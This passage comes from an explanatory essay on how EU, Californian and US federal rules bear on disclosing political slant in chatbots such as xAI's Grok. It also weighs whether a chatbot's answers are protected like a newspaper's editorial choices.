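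California's best defence is that summaries as general as OpenAI's satisfy the law. If they do, xAI has little to lose by complying, and Sokhansanj thinks its trade-secret claim becomes much weaker. But such a general summary would not reveal whether xAI had rewritten its training data for political reasons. If the state required enough detail to reveal that, xAI's objections would become much stronger.

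Owners could avoid this by showing sensitive details only to a regulator. SB 53, another California AI law, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. If owners could withhold rater instructions in a similar way, the public would have to rely on officials to read them fairly, which is a lot to ask when the subject is political bias.

### What vendors must show the US government

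President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025, about two weeks after xAI told Grok to distrust the media. It covers language models that federal agencies buy and sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally put partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

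Read literally, this comes closer than the European or Californian rules to forbidding what Musk's critics accuse him of, but it allows a slant that the owner discloses. It covers shifts to the left or right, though all the order's examples of ideology come from the left. The order lets vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results, and tells the government to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

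The White House budget office gave agencies their instructions in a December 2025 memo by its director, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The basic package is modest: an acceptable-use policy, a model or data card, guidance for users and a way for them to report bad answers. Agencies that want more can ask about training and tests for bias. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* says the memo tells vendors to measure and disclose their models' political bias.

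However, the vendor does the measuring. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for allowing this and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A company that had trained its model on a set of political questions could test it on similar ones and report that it was neutral. An agency would need its own test, or an outside one, to detect this.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and the memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, has since written an AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to parts of a draft, which included "unbiased AI principles". *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition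 rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the agency made some of the changes industry groups wanted and that the clause took effect on 19 October. Four days later, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had sent its buyers guidance on the same two principles.

A federal agency checks the product it buys, which may not be the one the public uses. In 2025 the business version of Grok came without xAI's editorial instructions, so an agency could test it and find it acceptable without learning anything about the public chatbot.

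| Rule | What becomes public | Would it reveal a political change in the training data? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Broad sources, size range, main websites, models that wrote synthetic data | Very unlikely | The AI Office, with corrections and fines |
| EU technical documentation | Nothing | Possibly, to officials who ask | The AI Office |
| California's AB 2013 | A high-level summary, including why the developer processed the data | Only if the developer is candid about its purpose | Mainly the state attorney general |
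| US order and budget office memo | Nothing automatically | Possibly, to the buyer, if it tests the model itself | The purchasing agency, which can end the contract |

### Whether a chatbot is like a newspaper

A newspaper owner may give the paper a political line, dismiss an editor who won't follow it and leave out the other side. If Grok is treated like a newspaper, Musk has the same right to decide what it argues, and a government that objects should have no say.

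This argument has considerable support in American law. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated the way social media companies select and order posts as a form of expression, and rejected improving ideological balance as a reason for a state to interfere.

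It is less clear that a chatbot's answers count as its owner's speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company that leaves a decision to an AI makes an expressive choice at all. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat chatbot output as protected speech. If courts develop Barrett's doubt, a lean that nobody intended could, oddly, have a weaker claim to protection than instructions to raters to penalise "woke" answers, which would have a strong claim as a human editorial choice.

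An owner could also use the newspaper comparison to avoid having to explain himself. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court let a man suing for defamation ask about a broadcaster's editorial decisions, but said that a law opening those decisions to inspection merely in the general public interest would be unconstitutional. If rater guidelines are like an editor's instructions, a law requiring Musk to publish them might be unconstitutional even if a law requiring a list of datasets is valid. This is one reason to press companies to publish such instructions voluntarily.

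Critics who want consumer protection reply that newspaper readers usually know the paper's politics, while Musk promotes Grok as truth-seeking. A false description of a product isn't protected just because the product produces text. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* compares AB 2013 to food and drug labelling, which industries also resisted. The comparison works better for copyright than for politics, since most users could not tell from a list of sources which way a chatbot leans.

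A deception case over the phrase "maximally truth-seeking" would probably fail, because courts tend to excuse vague boasts. A company's claim to have made its chatbot non-partisan would be easier to test, particularly if its rater guidelines favoured one side. An owner who openly sells a conservative chatbot, as Gab does, faces much less risk of such a case.

In *Tornillo*, the Court considered the complaint that a few owners dominated the news and still rejected the right of reply. Scale is therefore a weaker reason for government control than it first appears. Unlike a newspaper's articles, a chatbot's answers are private and can vary with the user, so a critic cannot see what Grok told a conservative in another conversation. That supports giving researchers access to old and new versions, but it is a poor reason to let the government set the answers.

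The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, has taken California's side against xAI. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require companies to disclose accurate and useful information about commercial products. This position distinguishes the right to choose a chatbot's slant from a right to conceal how the product works, though the distinction is hard to apply to rater guidelines, which bear on both.

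Government pressure also complicates the owner's claim. A government may choose which software to buy, but in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. A company that adjusts its chatbot to satisfy federal customers falls between those two cases. If one model is cheaper to maintain than two, the company may give all its users the version that fits the government's idea of neutrality.

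Musk complained about Grok before Trump signed the order, so the order cannot explain the June 2025 plan. Later changes are harder to judge because xAI now sells Grok to federal agencies. If xAI retrained Grok and moved it to the right, outsiders could not tell from the answers whether the company was following Musk's politics or the government's.
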